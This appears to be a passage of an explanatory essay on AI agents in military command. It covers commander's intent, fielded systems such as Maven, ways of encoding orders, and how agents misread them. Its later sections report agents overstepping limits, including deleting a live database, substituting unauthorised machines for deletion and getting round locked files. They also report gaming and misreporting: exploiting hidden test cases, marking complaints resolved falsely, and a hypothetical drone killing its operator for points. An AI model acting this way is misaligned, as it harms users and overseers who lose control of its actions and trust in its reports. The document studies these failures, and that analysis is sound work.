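# AI in military command: its influence on human decisions and the misreading of commander's intent

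## Commander's intent and the AI systems now used in command

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, its main tasks or method, and its end state (the situation the commander wants when the operation is over). Armies write it so that when the plan no longer works, subordinates can look for another way to achieve the purpose without waiting for new orders.

Until recently, only people prepared and acted on such statements. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now sifts much of the information that American and NATO commanders use to make decisions, and the US military is paying companies to build AI systems that turn orders in ordinary language into the movements of drones and robot boats.

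### Why armies tell subordinates the purpose

A commander plans with information that may be hours old. The people carrying out the plan face situations nobody foresaw, and their requests for instructions may arrive late or not at all. Tighter control from above helps only while communications work. The alternative is mission command, in which leaders state the aim and the limits, and subordinates choose how to act within them.

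The idea is often called by its German name, *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Prussian Army about 150 years ago and notes that some German units used it in both world wars. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) traces the American version to Civil War generals and reformers who combined Prussian technology and mobilisation with American tactics. After 1945, Generals William DePuy and Donn Starry drew lessons from German forces that had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front. Interest revived after Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control could not keep pace with events. In 2012 Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published a white paper on mission command, and the debate that followed led to the Army's 2019 manual on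 the subject, ADP 6-0.

Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also profess mission command, and NATO has made it the alliance's overarching command philosophy. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that practice varies much more than doctrine does.

Australian doctrine, which they quote, defines intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". The US Army lists key tasks in place of method. Here is an invented example in the American form, for an infantry company of a hundred or so soldiers:

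> Purpose: to let the brigade cross the river before first light, so that it can relieve the garrison to the east.
>
> Key tasks: seize the road bridge; keep enemy armour out of range of the crossing; keep the road through the town open.
>
> End state: the brigade is across, the company holds the far bank, and the people of the town are safe in their homes.

Suppose the enemy blows up the bridge an hour before the company arrives, making the first key task impossible. If the company's whole order was "seize the bridge", it could only report the loss and wait. A commander who knows the purpose can see that capturing the rubble would achieve nothing and that a ford two kilometres upstream would do just as well. The end state limits the commander's options, since it rules out shelling the town to clear the road.

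The statement leaves out a good deal, including how many losses the ford would be worth and whether the company may leave the town uncovered to reach it. The brigade commander relies on the company commander to know such things already.

### What mission command asks of a subordinate

Jensen and Kwon list seven principles on which the US Army builds mission command. Two come from the commander, who states the intent and gives orders that set the task but leave the method open. The other five are competence, trust, a shared understanding of the problem, disciplined initiative and a willingness to accept risk. The subordinate must be competent to do the task, and trust depends on that competence. In the Australian version, trust is also mutual and specific to a task, so a commander may trust a lieutenant with a night patrol but not with a river crossing.

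Shared understanding means that everyone involved sees the same problem. Australian doctrine makes the commander responsible for it, but most of it is built long before any operation. Jensen and Kwon describe how officers study the same historical battles, play the same tactical decision games and rehearse missions together, until a few words are enough for them to understand a whole way of acting. Disciplined initiative depends on this shared background. It is a duty to act when the situation changes, in line with the commander's purpose and within the commander's limits. In the example, going to the ford is disciplined initiative, while pressing on past the river because the enemy looks weak is undisciplined.

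It is unclear how much of this applies to machines. Hepworth and colleagues asked whether a machine could meet each principle of mission command. For several principles they answered "Yes and No", because it depends on the machine's job and the people around it. Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could state intent to an autonomous swarm if the soldier and the software shared a set of reference points. That is a demanding condition, since two officers need years of schooling and exercises to develop such a set.

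Commanders may also find it hard to judge what an AI system can do. They can usually assume that a person who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but this inference can fail with AI. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) looks at results from Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. One model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a human expert 30 hours. It failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols, who learned mission command in the military and runs dozens of AI agents at home as a hobby, still argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates and qualify them task by task. But he concedes that a person placed under command becomes answerable for their actions and an agent does not, so the commander has to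 take responsibility for all of the risk.

### Decision support, agents and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system filters information, makes assessments or proposes options, while a person formally decides. Examples include software that ranks possible targets on a map and software that drafts courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff presents to its commander.

No definition of an autonomous weapon system is universally accepted. The most commonly cited one, according to Hepworth and colleagues, comes from a 2023 US directive and depends on whether the weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Autonomy also comes in degrees. For example, a weapon may steer itself without choosing its target.

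An agent is software built to turn a goal into steps, use tools to carry them out and adjust to the results. It could be used for either decision support or weapon autonomy. The agents discussed here are built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Engineers give the model a memory of the steps already taken and tools it can operate, such as databases, search, other programs or a drone's controls. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes the loop in which such an agent works. With the river crossing as the goal, the loop would run roughly as follows.

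1. The agent reads the goal together with whatever it has about the situation: the intent statement, a map, the latest reports.
2. It breaks the goal into steps, such as checking the bridge, locating the enemy armour and picking a route.
3. It carries out a step through a tool, for instance by sending a drone to photograph the bridge.
4. It takes in the result. The photograph shows a gap where the middle span stood.
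5. It compares the result with the goal. The brigade still has no way across, so the agent changes the plan and goes round again, this time looking for a ford.

The agent looked for a ford without being told to. Older software could not have done so, because engineers had to foresee each goal and code it before deployment, such as sounding an alert when something crosses a perimeter or a battery runs low. Davidovic illustrates the difference with a commander who says in mid-operation that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. An agent can take that sentence as a new goal and start comparing camera feeds for a bit of colour that matches the hostage's clothes.

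The drawback of this flexibility arises in steps 2 and 5, where the agent works out what the goal requires and the commander may see only the result. Davidovic argues that initiative and interpretation, which used to belong to people, move into the software, and that in some lethal uses this leaves too little room for human judgment. The argument goes beyond the public evidence about deployment, as Davidovic admits, and it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using such agents in battle. Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defence company Anduril that already combines data from thousands of sensors, may not be built around a language model.

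Decision support can also come close to automated firing. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes trials in which a soldier approved a target on a phone or tablet and passed it on. Parts of Palantir's software can be set up so that, after the approval, the system itself connects the sensor to the weapon. This is still decision support because a person decides, though the decision is reduced to one touch of a screen.

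In January 2026 the US military filmed a test in which one lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three mock tanks within seconds. The video's narrator said the lead drone had identified what to hit. *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the contractor, Auterion, said a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If the narrator's account is right, the swarm comes close to the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

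### What is in use in late 2026

The most important fielded system is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support platform from the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find and track objects in drone and satellite images. Maven now combines many kinds of battlefield data on a digital map and identifies possible targets. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run operations, had Maven by March 2026, and US forces were relying on it in the war with Iran that month. In September, the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

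Funding grew similarly. The first contract, in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years and initially covered five commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget. His memo, which a reporter obtained for DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), ties Maven to CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to link all its sensors, weapons and decision-makers in one network.

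Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, a former naval officer, said in the same article that Maven had spread so fast partly because it had very little structure around it, and that formal training had lagged for the same reason. A former senior defence official quoted there distinguished a platform that shows commanders the situation from one through which they command. The official thought program-of-record status could turn Maven from the first kind into the second, so that it would run the targeting itself instead of proposing targets for people to review.

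NATO's own version of the Maven Smart System reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and its military headquarters announced this on 30 June, according to Rozouvan in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. The date is often given as August, when NATO (2026) ran the story again on the site of its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway. The platform can run AI models from different makers, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, and has security clearance to operate on NATO's classified network in real missions as well as exercises. In one large exercise, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, it automated the scripting of events and the opposing side's responses. The alliance has therefore established that the platform works and meets its headquarters' requirements, but the announcement contains no evidence on whether commanders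 make better decisions with it.

GenAI.mil has far more users and a more ordinary purpose. It gives staff of the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, access to commercial language models, starting with a version of Google's Gemini in December 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, and that the department was adding ChatGPT and Grok.

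Users can also build agents there. An official told Breaking Defense (2026) that users made over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and had run them about 1.1 million times by mid-April. That is about eleven uses per agent, and since a popular agent may account for thousands, many of the others probably had only one user. By late June the Department of War was citing hundreds of thousands of agents. These numbers are good evidence that military staff have got used to giving instructions to agents, but weak evidence of how much agents are used in command, because they include sessions for routine tasks such as travel claims as well as for battle plans.

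### What is on trial or on order

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which aims to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The strategy starts seven projects, including GenAI.mil, each with a single leader who must show progress monthly. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it. The strategy also calls for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. This fits poorly with mission command, where trust comes from long acquaintance, because a headquarters that has learned how one model interprets its orders could have a different model the next month.

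Another of the seven, Agent Network, comes closest to putting agents into a commander's decisions. The Department of War launched it in June with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. In the department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The agents support decisions but do not select or strike targets on their own. The release mentions testing throughout development and fielding, which suggests that the system is still entering service. Soldier Systems (2026) reported that the office in charge of it, the Chief Digital and AI Office, became the Super Intelligence Office on 18 November.

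Thunderforge, an earlier project, is meant for slower decisions. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, gave Scale AI a contract for AI-assisted planning, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pacific and European commands would get it first. Its planned uses include developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre of war, and running wargames in which agents play out a plan before anyone adopts it. The contract was for a prototype, so it does not show that Thunderforge has been fielded.

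The Defense Innovation Unit's prize challenge is the project that bears most directly on commander's intent. On 13 January 2026, the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that would turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. One person without special training could then direct many machines. Companies compete in rounds of rising difficulty, and those that fail a round drop out. On 19 November, the Pentagon said the program had advanced and it would publish results at the end, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until then, there is no public record of how well any entry converted orders into instructions.

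Breaking Defense quoted two sample orders from the guidance for competitors. One directs five craft to take up a formation. The other directs vehicles to hold position, save battery and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Pentagon group behind the prize when it opened, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Neither his list nor the samples include the purpose of the order. The second sample gives the vehicles a condition to watch for but no reason for it, so if a threat goes round the end of Line Bravo, they are no better off than the company that knew only to seize the bridge. They may also be unable to ask anyone, because the guidance requires the software to keep working when communications fail.

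Maven, Agent Network and Thunderforge leave the formal decision with a person but change what that person sees before making it. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), an essay by the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith in Military Strategy Magazine, argues more broadly that AI can shape how people interpret their purposes and which alternatives they consider. One question is how much this changes what commanders decide. Another, raised by the orchestrator, is what happens when an agent misreads its commander. From here on, "misreading" means a difference between what a commander meant by an order and what the agent takes it to require. It can occur even when the order's wording is clear and the agent follows it exactly.

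## Writing an order that a machine can carry out

A human boat crew would fill in much that the sample order about Line Bravo leaves out. The crew would assume that the line protects something, watch the gap at its end, and ignore a drifting fishing boat. Anyone who gives the same order to an agent has to decide how much of this to write down.

### What people fill in for themselves

*Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, separates explicit from implicit intent. Explicit intent is what orders and standing procedures state. Implicit intent consists of expectations, beliefs and values that people pick up from experience and seldom state, because they assume others share them. An order has to spell out more when the two parties share less implicit intent.

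The company commander who finds the bridge destroyed and considers the ford knows from training that heavy vehicles need a firm riverbed and banks they can climb. The officer also knows from common sense not to cross a ford in flood, and knows that the law of war prohibits shelling homes to save time. From working with the brigade commander, the officer may also know that this superior would rather arrive late than lose a platoon.

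An agent may have a fair amount of the first three kinds of knowledge, since developers train language models on vast amounts of text, probably including published field manuals. Holder's 2017 prediction that robots would be unable to use much implicit knowledge in the near term now looks too pessimistic. But no manual records how many vehicles a particular brigade commander would risk on a given night.

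People are also worse at reading intent than doctrine suggests. Holder describes a field experiment, published by Shattuck in 2000, in which battalion commanders wrote orders and company commanders wrote their own orders from them. Each company commander then received news that the mission had become impossible, or that it had finished early, and said what he would do next. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of 32 responses matched their intent, six of them poorly. How long the two officers had worked together made no significant difference. Some pairs disagreed about the meaning of basic terms such as "delay".

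With only 32 responses, the experiment can't show that long acquaintance is useless. It does suggest that an agent's reading of an order should not be compared with a perfect human reading, and that defining a few terms in writing is an easy way to help both humans and agents understand the order.

### What has to be written down

An order to an agent needs at least five things.

- The purpose, including any deadline, so that the agent can judge whether a substitute will do. A bridge three hours away would not get the brigade across before first light.
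- Priorities, which settle what to give up when the agent cannot have everything.
- Limits, meaning what the agent may not do even if it would serve the purpose, such as entering the town.
- Acceptable risk, in numbers where possible: how much delay, how great a chance of detection, how many lost drones.
- The events that require a report, and what to do if nobody answers.

Holder adds items that a person might not think to mention, such as a map grid that human and robot share, the current positions of friendly forces, and tasks that always take precedence, such as helping a casualty.

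The strongest evidence is for stating priorities. In a 2007 experiment that Holder reports, Winner and colleagues compared intent statements that prescribed a course of action with statements that ranked considerations such as risk and cost. The ranked statements led to more agreement about what the commander meant and to better adaptation. Holder suggests that robots would benefit in the same way, but the experiment tested only people.

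Key tasks are easier to encode. Matthew Corbett, an Army intelligence officer, proposes in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that drones carry a version of commander's intent to fall back on when jamming cuts them off. In his fictional example, a reconnaissance drone that loses contact visits preset areas in order, looks for listed types of equipment, and flies back towards its operator until it can transmit what it found. Corbett starts from key tasks because they are specific enough to become machine inputs. Their specificity is also a weakness. At the river, the easiest line of the order to encode, "seize the road bridge", was the first to become useless.

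How much to write depends on how much freedom the robot has. Holder sorts the possibilities into seven types, ordered roughly by how much reasoning they require.

| Type | Example | What the robot needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | Go to Waypoint 1 and watch | A list of commands, a route and a map |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | Go behind the parked car | A way to recognise objects and tell whose "behind" the speaker means |
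| 3. Performance condition | Go there undetected | Knowledge of terrain and lines of sight |
| 4. Determine tasking | Search the buildings in area A for threats | What counts as a threat here, where to look, and how sure to be before moving on |
| 5. Adaptation | Break off scouting to recover a casualty | A ranking of tasks, the planned end state and signs that the plan is failing |
| 6. Several humans | Take requests from a whole team | Each person's role and whose request comes first |
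| 7. No consistent human input | Take on a role and choose tasks that support it | Goals and end state, and a way to weigh risk against reward |

Holder thinks only type 4 and above really test intent, because in the simpler types the robot already has its task and chooses only how to do it. The vehicles given the order about Line Bravo have to work out what a threat is, so the order depends on type 4 knowledge even though it looks like type 1.

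An order can have too much detail. Holder warns that preparing a robot could take so much work that using it is no longer worthwhile. One way to avoid this is to put whatever stays the same, such as definitions and permanent limits, into standing instructions, and limit the order to what is specific to the mission.

### An order to a casualty-transport robot

Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional example to show how much an order of a few sentences must convey. An explosion leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of immediate surgery. Air defences make a helicopter too risky, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground and could draw fire onto the rest of the unit. Another runs under tree cover but may be blocked by debris. The most concealed is steep and slow and might drain the vehicle's energy.

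The commander has already told the vehicle to deliver the soldier to surgical care. The order that follows has four clauses.

The commander tells the vehicle to take the partly covered route. This order decides between the three options but leaves open whether the vehicle may switch to another if that route is blocked.

The order "Prioritise concealment over speed" ranks two aims but doesn't specify how much delay a gain in concealment justifies. Taken literally, it would justify waiting an hour to slightly lower the chance of detection. The commander's earlier guidance prevents this extreme by putting concealment first only within the allowable mission time. The order also doesn't mention keeping the soldier alive. The vehicle streams the soldier's vital signs throughout the journey, but the order gives no instruction for what to do if they worsen, when speed might matter more than concealment.

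One clause requires the vehicle to report immediately if its exposure to detection rises above "nominal limits". Those limits depend on a number someone stored in the software, which the commander may not know. The clause also leaves open whether the vehicle should carry on, hide or turn back while it reports.

The last clause requires the vehicle to notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a deviation from the route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, which is two minutes on a 40-minute journey. This clause is the most precise and the easiest to check, but it does not specify whether driving slowly along the planned route counts as a deviation, whether several small delays add up, or whether "notify" means "ask and wait".

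Several of these gaps appear in the story. The vehicle first confirms the mission in a back-brief, restating the order as it understands it. On the way it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%, and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves after hearing about it.

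Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, and most commanders would probably agree in this case. But nothing in the order covered a loss of contact. The vehicle went ahead because its software relaxes some constraints when communications fail, and a commander ought to know about a rule like that before giving the order. An enemy could also exploit the rule by jamming the vehicle's radio to loosen its limits.

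Hepworth and colleagues had taken their "Yes and No" answers about machines and mission command from a 2020 paper by Bunker for the Association of the United States Army. After working through the story, they revised the answer to "Yes" for commander's intent and mission orders. A story whose authors chose the ending is weak support for that. It is more useful as a way of finding what the order lacks. A fuller version might read:

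> The purpose is to get the casualty to the surgeons alive. Concealment takes priority over speed, but if vital signs fall below the medic's limits, speed takes priority. Never use the route across open ground. Ask me before total delay, from all causes, passes 5% of the original estimate. If I do not answer within one minute, you may let the delay reach 10%. If every permitted route would exceed 10%, use the quickest of them and keep calling.

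In this version, the ban on open ground has no exception, so the commander accepts that the soldier may die so that the rest of the unit stays hidden. The original order left that hard decision to the software or to chance.

### Four ways to encode an order

Hepworth and colleagues accept that a real vehicle would need the intent, the constraints and its possible actions in a form a machine can process. Several such forms exist, and they differ in how much of an order they can express.

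The simplest way to write an order that a machine can carry out is to choose it from a closed list of commands. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a list for drones. Speech recognition turns the operator's voice into text, and a small language model fills in four slots: an action, the drone or team it is for, any details such as a location, and a confidence score. The list permits 13 actions, including "inspect", "land" and "abort", and nine addressees. If the action is unclear, the model must enter "unknown". The software carries out a command when confidence is high, but the operator must confirm the command when confidence is middling and repeat it when confidence is low. Critical commands such as "abort" always need confirmation.

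The test ran 10,000 times on synthetic speech generated from 14 voice samples with 11 accents, and no real operators took part. The system got both the action and the addressee right in 70.5% of cases with clean audio and 62.9% with background noise. Without a step that corrects sound-alikes, such as "drone too" for "drone two", the figures were 50.6% and 42.5%. Most errors involved the addressee. In clean audio, the system chose the right action 91.5% of the time but the right drone or team only 75.4%. The researchers made the test hard on purpose, for example by leaving out the addressee in 15% of commands.

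Even so, the system wrongly carried out critical commands at a rate of 7.4% in clean audio and 15.3% in noise, when the goal was close to zero. It also confused "abort", which ends the mission, with "suspend", which makes a drone hover. A closed list of commands limits the mistakes a drone can make, but the drone can still carry out the wrong command from the list. The list also provides no way to state the purpose of an order.

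A behaviour tree is a branching diagram that a robot works through from the top, and it can hold a plan with alternatives. A "sequence" branch runs its steps in order and stops if one fails, while a "fallback" branch tries each option in turn until one works. The company's river crossing could be a fallback branch with the bridge first and the ford second, but only if someone had thought to include the ford.

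In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) had language models write such trees for simulated robot swarms. Their system translates a spoken or typed command into English and screens it for safety. A language model then arranges actions from an approved list into a tree. Finally, a parser, which is a program with fixed rules, rejects any tree that is badly formed or contains an unlisted action.

Majeed and Majid tested their chosen model on 50 commands it had not seen before. Without extra training or worked examples in its instructions, the model produced no trees that the parser accepted. After the model was trained on 2,063 synthetic pairs of commands and trees, the parser accepted 72% of its trees, and when the instructions also included two worked examples, it accepted 98% (49 of 50). But a tree can pass the parser and still be wrong. One test command tells the swarm to wander until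 it detects a target, approach it and turn red to signal success. A tree that turned the robots red before they had found anything could also pass. Majeed and Majid note that accepted trees can be wrong, and they list checks on meaning as future work.

A mission ontology allows a deeper check. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, which software can use to draw conclusions. Brutzman, Blais and Wu developed one at the Naval Postgraduate School with the defence company Raytheon and describe it in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2020). Its terms include goals, constraints, end conditions and the features of a vehicle. Each goal can end in success, failure or exception, and the order must state what comes next in each case. Exceptions include cases where the vehicle has broken a constraint or is about to break one.

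One of their missions is to rescue a sailor who has fallen overboard. The drone launches, goes to the sailor, tracks him until he is safe and returns. Analysts first draw these phases as a flow chart and write them in a structured command language. Software converts the result into the ontology, where queries check for missing prerequisites and contradictions. A simulation then runs the mission. Because the number of phases and endings is finite, analysts can check every path. The school's researchers did this for the missions of an earlier underwater vehicle, Aries.

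Brutzman and colleagues measure success by whether an order is complete and consistent, so they have no figure comparable to the percentages for speech. As a further test, the officer who approves the order should be able to say that the crew could carry it out themselves. The method requires preparation, because someone has to foresee the phases and the software can find contradictions only between facts that somebody has entered. A second mission, tracking a lifeboat beyond the horizon, also needs default behaviour for when contact fails. They list conditions that should end a task, including a deadline, low power, damage and a search that is no longer finding anything, but they left writing these into the command language for later.

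The last option is to give free text to a language model and let it plan. This is the only one of the four that accepts a purpose as the commander states it, and the only one that needs no list of actions or phases beforehand. It is also the hardest to check, because the result has no agreed format for a parser to check it against.

*As You Wish* (2026), a civilian paper, describes a system for farm robots that includes a check on the plan. One language model turns a request into a plan, and another turns the same request into temporal logic, a notation for statements that use terms such as "always", "never" and "eventually". Software then tests whether the plan satisfies the logic. Using two models lowers the risk that one model's mistake appears in both the plan and the logic used to test it. However, if the request is ambiguous and both models misread it the same way, the plan will still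 pass.

Accuracy is hard to measure with free text because the marker has to know what the speaker meant. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), which turns operators' commands into partial mission specifications for spacecraft, avoids this problem by writing each specification first and then generating a command from it, so that every command has a known right answer. The model may also abstain if it cannot produce a valid specification. Such tests measure whether a model can recover a meaning that the command contains, but they are less informative about orders whose author left something out.

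### One reconnaissance order in two forms

Suppose the company commander sends a drone to look at the ford. In free text the order might be:

> Find out whether the ford can take the brigade's vehicles, so that we know by 0300 whether to send them there. Photograph the depth gauge and both banks. Do not fly over the town. If there are people at the ford, stay well away from them and tell me. Keep enough battery to get home.

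The same order appears below as a set of goals, each with three possible endings, in the style of the Naval Postgraduate School. The number after each ending shows which goal comes next.

| Goal | Success | Failure | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fly to the ford | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2. Photograph the depth gauge, in at most three passes | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Photograph both banks, in at most three passes | 5 | 5 | 4 |
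| 4. Back off, report and wait five minutes for new orders | Follow new orders | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Return and report | End | Land and send position | Land and send position |

Three limits apply in addition to the table. The drone's map blocks all routes through the town. In goals 2 and 3, a person within 200 metres triggers an exception. In goals 1 to 4, a battery below 30% or a time after 0240 also triggers one.

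Writing the table required several decisions that the free text had left open. "Well away" became 200 metres, "enough battery" became 30%, and the photography got a stopping point. A person can check every path through the five goals for mistakes in a few minutes. If the battery limit also applied to goal 5, for example, a drone that turned for home at 29% would land at once, wherever it was. That mistake would be harder to spot in free text, because the agent would work out the details in flight.

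The table leaves out the reason for the flight. If a flood had carried away the depth gauge, a drone following the table would make three passes, photograph the banks and return without an answer. An agent with the free text could look for other evidence, such as fresh tyre tracks going into the water on one side and coming out on the other. But it could also decide that 50 metres is "well away". The closed list would leave out even more than the table, because it has actions for flying to the ford, inspecting it and returning, but none that means "unless there are people there".

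The Pentagon's orchestrator prize leans towards free text, at least for the person giving the order. Defense One (2026) quoted General Donovan as wanting to spare troops from "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Newsroom America reported in November that the evaluation also covers how well operators can understand the systems they direct. Plain language makes an order easier to give but does little to show the operator how the machine has interpreted it.

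A commander can get some of the benefits of both ordinary language and a checkable format, because the machine need not execute an order in the form the commander gives it. CommandSwarm and *OrbitTAMP* both turn ordinary language into something that software can check. For any important order, it makes sense to put the limits, risk figures and reporting events into a checkable form, and to keep the purpose and priorities beside them in the commander's own words. Software can then block a plan that would send the agent into the town or use too much battery, while the agent remains free to look for tyre tracks. The checks will not catch a plan that stays within every limit but serves the wrong purpose.

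## How an autonomous agent misreads an order

An agent can misread an order for at least seven reasons, and they need different remedies.

The military examples below are hypothetical unless a source is named. Most of the observed failures come from civilian software work, where agents write code and manage files. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates realised harm, where somebody suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where researchers showed that a failure was possible. In one case of realised harm, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

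### A limit that nobody wrote down

A robot bulldozer has orders to clear rubbish from the track to the ford. Engineers have put up white tape on short stakes beside the track to mark a minefield. A soldier would leave the tape alone, but the bulldozer's software may classify it as rubbish, and the order contains no instruction to leave it in place.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a civilian version of this problem. They asked four coding agents to tidy a folder that contained some junk and an old-looking file with the only copy of a system's passwords. Three deleted the passwords. In a larger test, one of the agents, Claude Code, never overstepped when the request included a paragraph on what it was allowed to touch. Without that paragraph, it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios.

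Writing limits down helps, but no commander can list them all. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a model that tended to treat any action as allowed unless it was "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". Soldiers learn the opposite habit for serious acts. If an order doesn't mention shelling a town, they don't take that as permission to do it.

The software around the model can make an agent somewhat more cautious. Qu and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs in OpenHands, a framework that stops to ask before continuing, and in 5.4–27.7% of runs in three more permissive products. But asking only works if somebody can answer, and the enemy may be jamming the radio at the river.

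### A reading that is too literal

A drone has orders to report any vehicle that crosses Line Bravo. An enemy column stops ten metres short of the line and sets up its guns. The drone doesn't report the column because no vehicle has crossed the line, and its log records full compliance with the order.

Users of civilian agents rarely complain of anything like this. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,623 cases, found in 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, in which an agent did not handle a task as its user expected. The agent failed to adapt to changed circumstances in only 0.5% of these cases, did work outside the task in 7.5%, and broke explicit instructions in 13%.

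Reddit posts are a poor measure of how often each failure happens, because people post about the failures they notice, and a missing report is easy to overlook. Still, based on these figures, a commander should probably worry at least as much about an agent that does too much as about one that follows the order too literally.

### An inference beyond what was authorised

A commander asks an autonomous agent, "Could we knock out the radar on the ridge before dawn?" The commander wants an opinion, but the agent mistakes the question for an order and starts moving armed drones into position.

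Lim and Neo (2026) tested for this mistake in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions and had an AI system continue each one in the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Three recent models still edited files in 6 to 31 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. The count includes even changes to comments and notes that a user might not mind.

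In another test, the models needed to change a file and found it locked. A lock can be a fault or a prohibition, but the models treated it as a fault and tried to get round it in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. After Lim and Neo added a written rule against changing locked files, two of the models stopped entirely, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. Overreach was mostly mild or absent, and about seven in ten runs across all the tests got the lowest possible score for it.

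A case in OpenAI's system card more closely resembles targeting. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete remote machines 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, shut down programs running on them and removed working files. An agent authorised to strike three numbered missile launchers could substitute other launchers in the same way.

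OpenAI reports that such behaviour was rare but more common than in the previous model, and that it could be more pronounced when the model's standing instructions stressed persistence. This matters for military users because their orders often stress persistence too.

### A number in place of the aim

It is hard to score how well an agent protects a river crossing, so the people who train or direct it may score it on something they can count instead. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical system that learns to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more valuable ones. Its tally would look good even though the more valuable targets were still in action.

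Civilian agents already do this. One Reddit user in the collection by Mittal and colleagues described a customer-support agent that was judged on how fast it resolved complaints. It began marking them as resolved before customers had confirmed a fix.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research had a similar problem when it measured how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model often reached correct answers through shortcuts, such as hidden test cases, instead of solving the problem. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, it could handle tasks of 11.3 hours if the shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, so judging it by correct answers alone would have overstated its ability more than twentyfold.

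The best-known military example is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone in training to destroy air-defence missiles. The operator sometimes refused it permission to attack, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", as Verdict quotes Hamilton, so it killed the operator. The Irish Times (2023) reported this as an official's account of a virtual test that the US military had staged. The Air Force then told The War Zone that it had run no such simulation and that the story was a "hypothetical thought experiment". The story clearly illustrates how a score can fail to match the aim it was meant to serve, but it is not evidence about any real drone.

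### Sub-goals that replace the goal

An agent with orders to guard the road to the ford posts a drone over a crossroads. The drone needs a radio relay, so the agent puts one on a hill. The relay looks exposed, so the agent sends two ground robots to protect it, and then a third. Each step makes sense given the one before, but by midnight most of the agent's machines are on the hill and the road is unguarded.

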